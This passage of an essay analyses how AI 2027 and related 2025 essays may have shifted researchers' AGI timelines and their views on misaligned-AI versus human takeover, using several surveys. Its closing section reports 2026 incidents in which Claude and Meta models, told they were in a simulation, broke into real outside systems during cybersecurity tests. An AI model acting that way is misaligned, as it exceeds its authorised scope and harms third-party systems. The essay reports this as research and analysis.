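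Collins found many AI threats compelling and chose this one because Collins's own background might offer the most insight there. Someone can have that reason to work on a problem without thinking it the most likely disaster. The list also puts Christiano's 2019 essay first, as a precursor, and labels Kulveit's the "anchor paper". So Collins read Christiano's essay as part of a course of study that began with its successors.

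### What *AI 2027* did to timelines and threat models

*AI 2027* reached much further outside the field. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. Vance said he was worried about such risks but doubted that the United States could pause if China did not. A politician can evidently take a failure story seriously and still conclude that racing is hard to avoid, even though racing leads to disaster in the story's worse ending.

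The essay could have changed either researchers' expectations about when AGI will arrive or their beliefs about what will go wrong. The title encouraged people to treat 2027 as the authors' forecast, which was only partly right. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive in another year.

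In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of superintelligence were 2027 and 2195, and those of his co-author Eli Lifland were 2028 and 2165. Kokotajlo therefore gave a probability of around 10% to superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, as it does in the story. A story has to give each event one date, so it can't show that kind of uncertainty.

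A February 2026 survey suggests that few influential people in the field had adopted the story's schedule. The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and only 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

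This doesn't rule out an effect on timelines. Nobody had asked the same people before *AI 2027* appeared, so an attendee whose forecast for AGI moved from 2045 to 2033 after reading it would look as if it had not influenced them. The survey also used a demanding definition of AGI, systems able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. One respondent said that counting only computer jobs would make their dates one to three years earlier.

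Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially the other way. So if *AI 2027* shortened someone's timeline, it may also have indirectly raised their concern about misaligned AI. But the same pattern would appear if respondents already expected AGI soon and worried about misaligned AI.

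The closest thing to a direct test used an earlier text of the same kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future of AI. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including an excerpt from that text and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the excerpt raised concern no more than the news article did.

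Only 87 of Field's 111 participants got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants' objections suggest why a scenario that gives dates may fail with technical readers. Some complained that extrapolating a trend on a graph is naive, and one dismissed the reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### The Summit survey and its critics

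The Summit organisers asked attendees whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest answer was on AI-enabled human takeover, where 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more" and the average was +0.78. Work on making the long-term future better, beyond survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mostly because of attendees with longer timelines.

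Kulveit objected in the comments that the organisers had partly created this result by inviting people who largely shared one cluster of views and giving them a reading list. Kulveit said that widely read memos by prominent people had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, and that the organisers had then polled the attendees and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. Kulveit guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

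The organiser who replied agreed that some talks and popular memos had stressed this risk, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had promoted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos on risks from aligned AI, meaning AI that obeys its owners, got many votes, while some that the organisers had picked got fewer. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before engaging with the memos, but did not have full data.

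These two accounts repeat, on a smaller scale, the dispute over Christiano's essay. If Kulveit is right, a few texts by respected authors took only weeks to change what influential people wanted funded. If the organiser is right, attendees voted for the memos because the memos put into words what they already believed. Comparing early answers with late ones might have settled the matter.

A majority would still have asked for more resources even if the memos had quite a large effect. If ten of the 43 had asked only because of the memos, the remaining 33 would still be 56% of the respondents. The memos would have to account for at least 14 of the 43, about a third, before the majority disappeared. This calculation doesn't address Kulveit's other complaint, because people chosen for their outlook may agree with each other whether or not they read anything.

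The answers also don't show that attendees thought human takeover was more likely than misaligned takeover. A respondent who gave misaligned takeover a 15% chance and human takeover 5% could sensibly vote to move resources to preventing human takeover if she thought nine-tenths of the funding already went to preventing misaligned takeover. One respondent wrote that their answers focused on what was most neglected, and another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. Kulveit added that some people probably took the question to be about dividing a fixed budget, and others about what should grow.

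*AI 2027* may have contributed to these answers. In its better ending, humans keep control of AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. Tom Davidson's discussion of human coups on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 may also have contributed. Another possible cause is that some attendees thought alignment was going fairly well. If AI systems will do what their owners want, it matters more who the owners are, and a person could reach that conclusion from experience with current models without reading any essay.

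### How the question shapes the answer

Surveys of wider groups are even weaker evidence of the 2025 essays' effects, because how worried researchers appear depends heavily on who is surveyed and what the questions are.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
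| UCL, summer 2024 | AI researchers who answered an open question (3,718) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

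The 77% and 3% figures are compatible, since a person can think a danger deserves concern and still worry more about fraud. Field's participants had more mixed views than the 77% suggests. In all, 43% of them agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, mostly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

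*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that surveys asking researchers for probabilities hide how varied and uncertain their views are. Its open question avoided suggesting an answer, but the UCL team still had to sort the replies into categories. Besides the 3.4% who named existential risk, 4.0% worried about alignment and control, 3.9% about a few actors gaining too much power, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about disempowerment. An alignment researcher might count all of these as one concern, which would make up as much as about 14% of the answers, or somewhat less if some replies fell into several categories.

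O'Donovan and colleagues published their results in March 2026, but their respondents had answered in summer 2024, before either of the 2025 essays existed. The 3% therefore can't show whether those essays persuaded AI researchers, though it could serve as a baseline if someone asked the same question again.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a far lower chance of causing extinction than AI experts did. The order reversed in 2026, when the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

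Like the definition in the institute's 2023 collaboration, these thresholds leave out a gradual loss of influence, so the forecasts could miss any effect of "Gradual Disempowerment". The institute's question about democracy comes closer to covering such a loss. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. That would include countries where AI had weakened the public's control over the state, but also ones where an ordinary strongman had won an election.

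### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 will make the later influence of the 2025 essays hard to isolate. In the institute's survey, which closed on 10 June, some forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI releases cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

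More direct evidence of dangerous behaviour came between 30 July and 9 September, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also confirmed a break-in by one of its models, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

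The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk had said that dangerous behaviour in practice would change their minds more than theory would. Incidents of such behaviour are therefore a strong rival explanation for any later rise in the share researchers give to misaligned AI, even among people who have read *AI 2027*. The export controls could lower that share, because researchers who lost access to a model overnight had a new reason to worry about who controls AI.

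One funder, the Foresight Institute, has already named these events as a motive. In the insurance and governance part of its 2026 call, it described the summer as "a wake-up call for AI risk", citing an unreleased model that hacked another company during a test and the export controls on two models. It gave neither essay comparable credit in that part. The Summit survey dates from February, before the incidents, so the concern about human takeover it recorded can't be a response to them.
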